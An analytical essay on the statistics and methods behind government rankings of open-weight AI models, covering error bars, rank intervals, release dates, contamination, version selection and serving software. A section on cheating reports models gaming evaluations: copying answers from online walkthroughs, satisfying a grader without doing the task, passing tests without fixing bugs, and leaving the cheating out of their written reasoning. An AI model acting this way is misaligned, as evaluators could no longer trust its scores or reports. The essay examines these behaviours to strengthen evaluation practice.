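The standard errors in the table may be too small for a claim about capability. OTIS-AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so V4 can't have scored 97.1% in a single run. Its score matches 204 right answers out of 210, or seven runs. The printed standard error of 1.2 matches a formula that treats the 210 attempts as if each were on a different problem.

How much this matters depends on where the six wrong answers fell. If V4 missed six different problems once each, the standard error is a little over 1 point by any reasonable method. If all six misses were on one problem, V4's average on these exact 30 problems is known to within about 0.5 points, because it got the other 29 right every time. But its expected score on 30 new problems of the same kind is uncertain by nearly 3 points, because that score depends heavily on how often a problem this hard for V4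 turns up.

NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the agency's publication AI 800-3, calls the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Calling a model "most capable" is a claim about its generalized accuracy, since those 30 problems don't matter in themselves. When CAISI and another NIST laboratory analysed 22 models on three benchmarks, they found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

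Running a model on the same questions again reduces only part of the uncertainty in its score. NIST splits the variation in results into inconsistency on the same question and differences between questions. On two sets of reasoning tasks with the same average score of roughly 83%, models answered the same question more consistently when it was about simple tables than when it was about formal logic. But their success varied more from one table question to the next than from one logic question to the next. Repeating the table questions would therefore reduce the uncertainty less than writing new ones.

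NIST recommends that evaluators consider generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields. These models resemble CAISI's IRT fit but treat the questions as a sample from a larger population. On GPQA Diamond, they gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. The method requires extra assumptions about how question difficulty is distributed, but it also gives evaluators some ways to check them.

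None of these methods covers a change in the test set-up. CAISI's assessment scores GLM-5.2 at 21.4 ± 0.9 on ExploitBench. Six days after that assessment came out, UK AISI and CAISI gave the same model 24% on the same benchmark. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists Z.ai's own figure as 24.4. The two government figures differ by nearly three times the reported standard error, and by at least as much as any directly measured gap between GLM-5.2 and V4. A lead of one or two points can therefore disappear for reasons the error bars don't cover.

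### From an error on the score to an error on the rank

If five models have nearly the same ability, an evaluator can know each score to within two points and still not know which model is first. The top score is also likely to be too high, because a model is more likely to rank first when random error raises its score. With three equally good models and a standard error of 2 points each, the top score is on average 1.7 points above that model's true level.

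Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build confidence intervals for model ranks. They compare each model with every rival, testing whether the rival is better or worse. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of rivals that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. Because running more tests increases the chance of a false alarm, they use Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows.

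CAISI's table allows a rough version of this, without pairing. On SWE-Bench Verified, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 are clearly better than GLM-5.2. GPT-5.5 leads it by 5.7 points, or 2.1 combined standard errors, which would be significant for a single comparison but isn't after correcting for four. V4 isn't clearly worse, so GLM-5.2's rank among the five could be anywhere from third to fifth. On GPQA Diamond, no model differs significantly from GLM-5.2, so its rank could be anywhere from first to fifth. When only the two open-weight models are ranked, its interval is first to second on all seven benchmarks with direct scores for both.

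An evaluator can establish that GLM-5.2 was first without settling the order of the other models. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls a pair of models "statistically resolved" when the confidence interval for their difference excludes zero. A first place is resolved when the leader's difference from every rival meets this test.

The result of such a test depends on what counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini compared 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, using 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they counted every answer separately, each model had 570,000 observations and the models were clearly distinguishable. When they counted each subject as one observation, to allow for subjects that the test might have included but didn't, the intervals overlapped and three models could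 each have been fourth. The average scores were identical in both analyses, but the first compared the models on these particular items and the second compared them on subjects like these.

GLM-5.2 leads V4 by an average of 1.5 points across CAISI's eight shared benchmarks, with a standard error of 1.0 when each benchmark again counts as one observation. This doesn't establish which model ranks higher either, and the calculation treats V4's imputed CTF-Archive score as if it were measured.

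With enough data, even trivial gaps become statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting a margin in advance, such as 2 percentage points, and testing whether the lead exceeds it. By that standard, five of the seven directly measured gaps between GLM-5.2 and V4 would be practical ties even if the scores had no error.

Neuhof and Benjamini's related paper, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), extends the method to a task that nobody has run yet. They collect a model's rank intervals on all existing tasks and discard a set share of the most extreme endpoints, which leaves a range for its likely rank on the next task. This works only if the next task comes from the same population as the old ones. They also tested the bootstrap, a popular shortcut that redraws the data at random many times and records how often the ranks change. In simulations with tied models, the bootstrap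 intervals contained the true ranks only about 66% of the time, against 98% for intervals built from pairwise tests. This matters in close contests for first place, where ties or near-ties are likely.

CAISI doesn't put a number on "probably". If the word means that GLM-5.2 was more likely than not to be better than V4, the results support it, since the rough pooled estimate of that probability is 87–92%. They don't show that repeating the tests would almost certainly confirm the lead. But CAISI's claim covers every open-weight model then available, not just V4.

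### The rivals in the field

CAISI's overall chart is based on a fit of 35 models, which the report doesn't list. According to its caption, the chart compares the most capable American and Chinese models, so it provides no evidence about open-weight models from other countries, such as those of the French company Mistral.

The most important model missing from the capability results table is Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. CAISI had access to it, since the appendix mentions it among the models in the safeguards tests. It may be among the 35. CodeSOTA, a website that compiles benchmark scores, listed it in April 2026 at 90.5% on GPQA Diamond, just ahead of V4 at 90.1%. Scores from different set-ups are hard to compare, and nearly every leading model does well on that benchmark, but CAISI should still have included a model that was level with V4 on one of its chosen tests.

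The other missing models matter less. OpenAI's gpt-oss had already fallen behind Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and Z.ai had replaced GLM-5.1 with GLM-5.2. It would be surprising if either were the best open-weight model of June 2026.

For its July study of cyber skills, UK AISI chose the same two models as CAISI, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, as the candidates to lead open-weight cyber capability at release. This gives some support to CAISI's choice of rivals, but evaluators have to choose candidates before testing them, and both institutes may have relied on the same public scores. UK AISI's choice was also limited to cyber, where Kimi K2.6 could have been weak without being weak overall.

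Each close rival lowers the probability that one model beats them all. Suppose GLM-5.2 had a 90% chance of being better than V4 and an 80% chance of being better than Kimi K2.6. If these were independent, the chance of being better than both would be 72%. In practice it would be somewhat higher, because both comparisons use the same GLM-5.2 scores, so any error in those scores would shift both in the same direction. With one or two such rivals, "probably" could still be accurate, but 92% would be too high.

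### Release dates and the holder of the title

GLM-5.2 is the easy case because its weights repository on Hugging Face dates from the day of its launch, according to SemiAnalysis. CAISI published its assessment a month later, but the delay doesn't undermine the claim about the model released in June, because downloaded weights don't change.

The developers of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 opened the models to users before publishing the weights. GLM-5.3 was available through Z.ai's paid interface and coding products for two weeks before its weights were released on August 28, as SemiAnalysis noted. Z.ai said it needed two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The weights released on August 28 may therefore not have behaved exactly like the service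 that opened on August 14.

When a model is released before its weights, "when it was released" can mean either date. CAISI tends to use the earlier one. The joint page on Kimi K3 gives July 16 as the release date and describes the model as "slated for open-weight release by July 27". NIST likewise dates the release of GLM-5.3 to August 14 and mentions the weights separately. UK AISI, by contrast, planned to add Kimi K3 to its study of open-weight models only once the weights were public.

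The difference changes which model ranks first. This is clearest for cyber capability, where the three models share government evaluations. UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 in July, and in September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues report. If Moonshot kept to its date, the sequence was as follows.

| Period in 2026 | Leader, if users' first access counts as release | Leader, if publication of the weights counts as release |
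|---|---|---|
| June 16 to July 15 | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2 |
| July 16 to July 26 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
| July 27 to August 13 | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 |
| August 14 to August 27 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
| August 28 to September 17 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3 |

The two definitions give different leaders for 25 of these 94 days. GLM-5.2 led for 30 days if release means access, and it lost the lead the day before CAISI's assessment appeared. If release means downloadable weights, it led for 41 days and was still ahead on the day the assessment was published. The second definition fits the term "open-weight" better, because a model is closed-weight until people outside the company can download its weights, even if the company has promised to release them.

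The evidence for the July change is also thinner than that for GLM-5.2. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the two institutes could run only some of their tests. Its aggregate cyber rating came from 41 ExploitBench tasks alone and had a wider confidence interval than the other models' ratings. The institutes didn't rate its general capability. The launch of GLM-5.3 changed the leader in cyber. On the general Intelligence Index, GLM-5.3 only tied Kimi K3 for first place among open models, with a score of 60, according to Z.ai figures in IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

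The same score could look quite different in the two weeks before the weights came out. On August 18, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* labelled the model "proprietary" and ranked it eighth of 181. The firm compares proprietary models with all models in the same price range, open or closed, but compares open-weight models only with open-weight models of similar size. Publishing the weights would therefore move GLM-5.3 into a different comparison group, even though its answers would stay the same.

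Even after August 28, a stricter definition of "open" could exclude GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2 came with the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. GLM-5.3 has its own licence, under which companies with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before they offer the model to others as a service, IT之家 reports. Artificial Analysis has a separate label for models whose weights are public but whose commercial use is restricted. If a ranking left out all such models, GLM-5.3 might be excluded and a different model might lead on the same scores.

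## "Uncontaminated": whether the model had seen the test, or the test was chosen to suit it

Eight of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's table for GLM-5.2 are public. The exception is PortBench, which tests rewriting command-line programs in another language. GLM-5.2 scored slightly below DeepSeek V4 Pro on it. So all the evidence in the table that GLM-5.2 was the better of the two comes from public tasks, which may have been in either developer's training data.

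CAISI treats this difference as important. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in capability. CAISI answered that the model was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an "uncontaminated" software benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

A score can exceed the model's real ability because of contamination, in training or during the test, or because the model exploits a flaw in the scoring program. A developer can also raise scores by training on near copies of the test items or on another model's answers to similar questions, or by publishing only the benchmarks and model versions with good scores.

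Contamination and favourable test selection distort a ranking only if they affect some models more than others. If all the models had memorised the same fifth of a benchmark, every score would be too high but the order would stay the same.

### Answers learned in training

The tasks in SWE-Bench Verified are old bugs from public code repositories, and the same repositories contain the fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test of whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorised these fixes. For each task, another OpenAI model, GPT-5, had 15 turns to draw out what each of the three had memorised. All three reproduced the fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. For one task, Gemini 3 Flash gave the new code and its line numbers from the task ID alone.

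A model can also benefit from background knowledge that it shouldn't have. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had such a parameter.

Training on near copies of a test can raise a model's score even when the training data contains no test items. Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, is a website where users compare anonymous replies from two models and vote for the better one. ArenaHard is a fixed test made of the same kind of prompts. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from the Arena. The model won 23.5% of its ArenaHard comparisons when trained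 without Arena data and 49.9% when 70% of the data came from the Arena, while its results on other tasks improved little.

Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a practice known as distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, which had tested GLM-5.2 on security investigations, suggested it might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

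Even if Graphistry is right, GLM-5.2's scores could still be a fair measure of its ability, because a model can learn real skills from a stronger model's answers. But it can also learn benchmark answers that the stronger model had memorised. And if the developer mainly gave the stronger model benchmark-like questions, the new model may be much weaker at other tasks.

### Three ways to look for contamination

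The most direct check is to write a new test that closely matches the old one and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems from 2021. People working without AI help wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and the researchers matched them to the old ones by number of steps and size of answer. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.

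Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems than on GSM8k. Scores dropped for nearly all the Phi and Mistral models, but hardly at all for the frontier models of the time. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8k problems also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised part of the test. Models whose scores dropped could still be capable of arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, fell by 6% but solved over half of the new problems.

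A model that does equally well on both tests may still have seen the old one. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that Mistral had cleaned the training data for that model alone. A better explanation was that Mistral Large could solve such problems whether or not it had seen them. The method also can't catch a developer who trains on thousands of similar problems, since this raises both scores. And it's much harder to write a matching set of software repairs than one of arithmetic problems.

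Another check compares a model's results on tasks from before and after its training data ends. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes a study that tested GPT-4 on newer competition problems and found a "cliff like decline" on the medium and hard ones. But the newer problems may have been harder, and developers don't always reveal when their training data ends.

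Contamination is easier to rule out with open-weight models, because published weights can't contain anything written after their release. CAISI didn't use such later material in its public benchmarks for GLM-5.2. The weights came out in June 2026, but the mathematics sets come from contests of 2024 and 2025, and the flaws in ExploitBench date from after 2023. An evaluator who wants to rank a model within weeks of its release has little time to collect newer tasks.

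Memorisation probes check the model itself for traces of the test. OpenAI's questioning of the three models is one kind. GPT-5 had the real fix and could give it away, so OpenAI used a further model to check for leaks. Other probes measure how probable the model finds a benchmark's text, because models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. This is easier with open weights because the evaluator can read off the probability of every token.

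A developer can defeat these probes, even by accident. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on half the questions from each of six benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. It scored 8.8 points higher on average than a model with clean training. Given one question the model had seen and one it hadn't, the best of ten detectors rated the seen one as more suspicious 89% of the time.

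They then briefly trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding right answers to clean problems. The detectors became less accurate, but the model still scored 5.0 points more than a clean model with the same extra training. In another experiment, they took models that were already strong at reasoning and trained them on the benchmarks as a last step. Nearly all the detectors then did about as well as random guessing.

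Wang and colleagues used at most 156 steps of reinforcement learning, far fewer than some advanced open models go through. A clean result from one of these detectors is therefore weak evidence that a model like GLM-5.2 or V4 hasn't seen a benchmark. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a newer detector for such models. It prompts the model for a second, different answer, and if the model's uncertainty follows nearly the same pattern in both answers, that counts as a sign of memorisation.

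### Scores that are too good for the test

Errors in a benchmark can also expose contamination. OpenAI had engineers review 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, chosen because its o3 model didn't reliably solve them in 64 runs. The engineers found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, and others checked for features that the task description didn't mention. A model that solved every sound task and none of these 82 would score about 84%.

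FlowHunt's *DeepSeek*, a page of collected scores, puts V4 Pro at 96.4% on SWE-Bench Verified. If that result used the original tests, the model passed at least 64 of the flawed tasks. It may have guessed what some tests wanted, but memory of the real fixes would be a simpler explanation for so many. The same page gives V4 Pro 62.8% on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks that its makers wrote from scratch. V4 Pro ranks second of 22 models on the old benchmark and tenth of 17 on the new one. (These scores appear to be for the version of August 2026, which has almost the same DeepSWE score in NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*. CAISI tested the April version.)

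OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-Bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less contamination, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are also broken, including some with tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass.

CAISI still uses SWE-Bench Verified, where GLM-5.2 leads V4 by 1.7 points. OpenAI probed only three closed American models, so its results don't show whether this lead is real. But they make it unlikely that contamination is limited to Chinese developers' models.

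### Answers found during the test

A model can cheat on a test that it never saw in training. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman on CAISI's research blog, describes two kinds of cheating: finding the solution instead of working it out, and gaming the scoring program. In 2025 CAISI used an AI tool to search its old test logs for both kinds, and people confirmed the cases where the cheating succeeded.

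Cybench consists of past hacking contests in which the answer is a secret string, and many have walkthroughs online. CAISI found that GPT-5 had downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text in the format of the answer, and submitted what it found. The logs contained three such Cybench solutions by GPT-5 and one by o3, but none by the DeepSeek models.

A model can game the scoring program even on unpublished tasks. In CVE-Bench, a model has to attack a server through a particular software flaw, and CAISI has its own version with some private tasks. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to use the flaw to make a server hang. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring program counted this as a success.

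Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but even a few cases can change a close ranking. On SWE-Bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with code that satisfied the tests without fixing the bug. This added one percentage point to its score, more than half of GLM-5.2's lead over V4 on that benchmark.

Newer models still try to cheat on tests. CyberScoop reported in 2026 that UK AISI had tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models for cheating on hacking challenges, and all five attempted it. The models often didn't mention it in their written reasoning, so evaluators have to look at what the models did. CAISI recommends using AI tools to read the logs because spot checks can miss rare cases. It also encourages evaluators to describe their reviews when they publish results, though its own GLM-5.2 assessment doesn't describe one.

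### Choosing which version to show

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, in April 2025. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that a version of the model took second place on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But this wasn't the version that people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model "was a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's launch announcement, also quoted by Willison, had attributed the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version".

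LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the customised model's replies were consistently longer, with more formatting and many emoticons. When LMArena tested the public version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o.

Meta had also tested many other versions in private. Singh and colleagues counted 27 on the Arena shortly before the launch of Llama 4. At the time, the site let some developers test several versions and publish only the best score, which gives an advantage even if the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

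Each of those scores had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 22 points above its true level by chance alone. Versions that differ give a developer a wider range of scores to choose from. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models fell between them.

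CAISI avoids the Maverick problem with open-weight models by testing the published weights, so a developer can't give it a special version. A developer can still use public benchmarks to choose which version to publish, and that version's scores on those benchmarks will then tend to be a little too high.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro on two sets of tests

When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, its own results put the model close to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI found it well behind Opus 4.6 on several other tests, and so put it about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's figures implied about two. GPT-5.4 isn't in CAISI's table, so Opus 4.6 is the best comparison. The scores below, in per cent, compare CAISI's results with those from DeepSeek and from *DeepSeek V4*, a web page that reproduces the technical report.

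| Benchmark | Tasks | V4 (DeepSeek) | Opus 4.6 (DeepSeek) | V4 (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | public | 90.1 | 91.3 | 90 | 91 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | public | 80.6 | 80.8 | 74 | 79 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | public | 55.4 | 57.3 | | |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | public | 67.9 | 65.4 | | |
| CTF-Archive | public | | | 32, partly estimated | 46 |
| PortBench | unpublished | | | 44 | 60 |
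| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | unpublished | | | 46 | 63 |

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which a model must work out a rule from a few examples. V4 is 16 and 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on the two unpublished benchmarks. This could be because V4 had trained on the public tests, because DeepSeek chose benchmarks that suited the model, because the unpublished benchmarks test different skills, or because CAISI's set-up suited V4 less well.

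Contamination would explain why V4 does well on public tests and badly on unpublished ones, but V4 is also 14 points behind on CTF-Archive, which is public. V4 may not have trained on that benchmark. The scores also fit a simpler description, in which V4 matches Opus 4.6 on questions with short answers and falls behind on abstract puzzles and on long tasks that require tools. All of CAISI's short-answer tests in science and mathematics are public, so its results can't separate these two explanations.

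The closest comparison between a public and an unpublished test is in software. V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 16 on PortBench, which is unpublished. CAISI didn't publish standard errors for Opus 4.6, but if they resemble those of similar models, the 16-point gap is about 2.4 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that V4 is worse at PortBench. The 11-point difference between the two gaps is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it isn't clear that V4 does worse on the unpublished test than its public result would lead us to expect.

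American models also differ greatly from one another on PortBench. In CAISI's July table, Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified but lost to it by 17 on PortBench. Opus 4.8 also scored 8 points higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified but less than one point higher on PortBench. If a good public score and a weak PortBench score proved contamination, Opus 4.8 would count as contaminated too. The two benchmarks may simply require different skills, since one involves repairing a few lines in a large project and the other involves rewriting a whole program.

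DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks clearly matters, although it didn't hide every loss. V4 trails Opus 4.6 on seven of the nine tests of tool use and multi-step work that DeepSeek reports, though by less than two points on five of those seven. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't choose them to make V4 look bad. However, its chart comparing the two sets of benchmarks shows only those of its own on which V4 lags. It leaves out, for example, the three mathematics benchmarks on which V4 beat Opus 4.6. Readers who see only that chart will underestimate V4.

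DeepSeek and CAISI both used SWE-Bench Verified, and their results show the effect of the set-up. V4 is 0.2 points behind Opus 4.6 in DeepSeek's figures and 5 points behind in CAISI's. Neither contamination nor the choice of benchmark can explain the difference, because the tasks are the same. CAISI attributes its generally lower scores on this test to differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets, and chance may also have played a part. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond result, which makes a serious error in running the model unlikely. But GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions, so this check can't establish whether CAISI's scaffold let V4 perform as well as it could on long tasks.

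A result from DeepSeek itself supports CAISI's lower ranking. According to ForkLog, the company tested V4 on internal development, debugging and code restructuring tasks. V4 scored 67%, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 47% and Opus 4.5 at 70%. It was therefore slightly behind Opus 4.5 on DeepSeek's private test, although it nearly equalled Opus 4.5's successor on public ones.

V4 was probably weaker than Opus 4.6 at long software tasks, and DeepSeek's public benchmarks made the gap look too small. How much contamination contributed to this is unknown. A better experiment would compare public and unpublished tasks of the same kind, as Zhang and colleagues did with arithmetic. ARC-AGI-2 has both a public and a semi-private set, so an evaluator could run both models on each and see whether V4's score drops more than Opus 4.6's on the semi-private set.

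### Unpublished hacking tasks that favoured a Chinese model

Unpublished tests don't always make Chinese models look worse. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, tested models on ten hacking scenarios that reproduced unpublished security flaws he and his colleagues had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. A model got full marks only if it found and exploited a flaw without help. GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, outperformed Opus 4.6.

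Lebovic was responding to a White House memorandum on distillation, which said that distilled models "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" without matching the original. By then, some people were alleging that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.1 from Opus 4.6. If that is true, GLM-5.1 outperformed the model it was distilled from on tasks that neither could have memorised.

The test could also expose a model with inflated public scores. Qwen 3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did well on public benchmarks but very badly on the ten scenarios. Its successor, Qwen 3.6 Plus, beat Opus 4.6. American models still led, with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ahead of GLM-5.1.

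Ten scenarios from one team are a small sample, and they cover a single skill. But the result fits what CAISI later found for GLM-5.2, which was about level with Opus 4.6 in cyber and 18 points behind it on PortBench. GLM models seem to be relatively good at hacking and relatively weak at rewriting programs, which would explain why they do better on one set of unpublished tasks than on another.

### Keeping a test secret

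CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and V4 on its own servers, so it could give them private tasks without showing the tasks to anyone else. But it reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, whose hosts could have seen the PortBench tasks, though not the hidden test cases that CAISI uses for scoring.

If a developer trained on such tasks, its next model would have an unfair advantage over open-weight rivals, and the American lead would look larger than it is. There is no evidence that this has happened with PortBench. Zhang and colleagues faced the same risk when they sent GSM1k to closed models. They believed that companies typically don't train on such data, but withheld a few problems in case that belief was wrong.

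On Chatbot Arena, closed-weight developers received much more of the test data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. This was partly because a developer that serves its own model receives every prompt users send to it. Developers whose models ran on someone else's servers could often get only public data or a 20% share.

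Similarly, the ARC Prize Foundation calls its ARC-AGI-2 set "semi-private" because a limited number of third parties may have seen the tasks. Replacing tasks regularly can limit the damage, but good tasks are expensive to write.

Software might allow an evaluator and a developer to run a test without revealing their secrets to each other. In March 2026, CAISI (2026) announced a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes such software, to study evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. OpenMined's PySyft program lets researchers analyse information without seeing it, according to ExecutiveGov. If this worked for large models, CAISI could test a closed-weight model without giving the developer PortBench or receiving the weights.

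Another part of NIST takes the more traditional approach of hiding test data from developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, launched in July 2026, offers them voluntary tests on this data in a closed-off computing environment. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) reports that the first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None of them tests the software, hacking or mathematics skills behind CAISI's rankings of open-weight models.

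## "Comparable": whether the models were tested under equal conditions

Even on tasks that are new to every model, a score depends on how the evaluator runs the model. A fair test can mean running every model under identical conditions, or running each under the conditions in which it does best. These two standards conflict, and the choice between them can reverse a ranking. Here are invented scores, in per cent, for two models on one software benchmark.

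| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Scaffold 3, written for model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 62 | 76 |
| Model B | 64 | 73 | not run |

An evaluator who uses scaffold 1 for both models ranks A first, by 70 to 64. One who takes the better of each model's first two scores ranks B first, by 73 to 70. If engineers then spend a month writing scaffold 3 for A, it scores 76 and returns to first place, but perhaps only because nobody spent a month writing a scaffold for B.

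Identical conditions do remove one kind of error. Write the score of model $m$ in set-up $c$ as

$$s_{mc} = a_m + b_c + e_{mc},$$

where $a_m$ is the model's ability, $b_c$ is the amount by which the set-up raises or lowers every score, and $e_{mc}$ is whatever is peculiar to that model in that set-up. If both models run in the same set-up, the gap between them is $(a_A - a_B) + (e_{Ac} - e_{Bc})$. The common effect $b_c$ has cancelled, but the peculiar effects haven't. A scaffold that costs every model five points does no harm to a ranking, while one that costs only model B five points may decide it.

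CAISI tends to report lower SWE-Bench Verified scores than other evaluators, which affects comparisons when some models lose more than others. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 7 points lower in CAISI's tests than in DeepSeek's, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored only about 2 points lower. Chance may account for part of this difference, since V4's score has a standard error of 2.8.

CAISI mixes the two ideals. It gives all models the same scaffold and token budget on a given benchmark, but for models it hosts itself, it follows the developer's advice on settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token.

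### The software around the weights

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and V4 itself instead of using services from Z.ai, DeepSeek or other companies that host the models. It warns that tests run through those services might give different results.

Someone who downloads weights needs at least three more pieces of software to run them. An inference engine does the calculations. A chat template turns a conversation into the exact text format the model learned in training. A parser finds the tool commands in the model's output. CAISI lists the chips it used for GLM-5.2 but not the inference engine.

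Mistakes in these pieces can make a good model perform far worse. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular open-source inference engine, with 4,000 test requests. The model produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on the same requests through Moonshot's own service.

The engineer found three faults. vLLM dropped a setting, so prompts lacked the marker for the start of the model's reply, and Kimi often continued the conversation in plain text. vLLM also converted empty messages into a small data structure, which the template printed into the prompt as gibberish. And the parser threw away valid tool calls if their labels lacked an expected prefix. After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000.

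Most of the remaining gap arose because Kimi sometimes called tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents this by restricting the model to tokens that fit the offered tools, but vLLM had no such feature. So some of Kimi's reliability came from Moonshot's software rather than the weights. Evaluators of closed-weight models never have to separate the two, because the developer's software comes with the model.

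Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares the companies that host its models. In November 2025, the share of Kimi K2 Thinking's tool calls in the correct format ranged from 100% on Moonshot's own service to 83% on Chutes. For an older version of Kimi K2, six of the 16 set-ups scored between 72% and 76%. Moonshot sells access to its models, so it benefits if rival hosts look bad, but it publishes the test program and half of the test data for others to check.

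Artificial Analysis (2026) has no such stake in Kimi or GLM. It runs the official weights on its own servers as a reference, gives hosts the same three tests (tool calls, hard exam questions and questions about long documents), and reports each host's result as a percentage of the reference. Its *GLM-5.2 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* lists results for 11 hosts. Nine reached at least 93%, but Scaleway reached 75% and DeepInfra 73%. Its *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists results for OpenAI's open-weight model from 78% on Google Vertex to 104% on Amazon Bedrock.

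When GLM-5.2 scored low, the cause was often a limit on reply length that cut the model off before it had finished reasoning. On the exam questions, the hosts with the tightest limits got half the reference score or less. For V4, most hosts matched the reference. An evaluator who tested the models through poorly chosen hosts could therefore have ranked V4 above GLM-5.2 because of a reply limit.

A host's results also change from week to week. Willison's *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (2025) reported that in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored 93.3% on a mathematics test with most hosts but 80% on Microsoft's Azure. Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the request for high reasoning effort. Microsoft fixed this, and Azure's score rose to 93.3% within days. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that hosts were noticeably worse at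 serving the newer GLM-4.6 than established models. This is a problem for release-time rankings, because evaluators want to test a model in the same weeks that the software for it has the most bugs.

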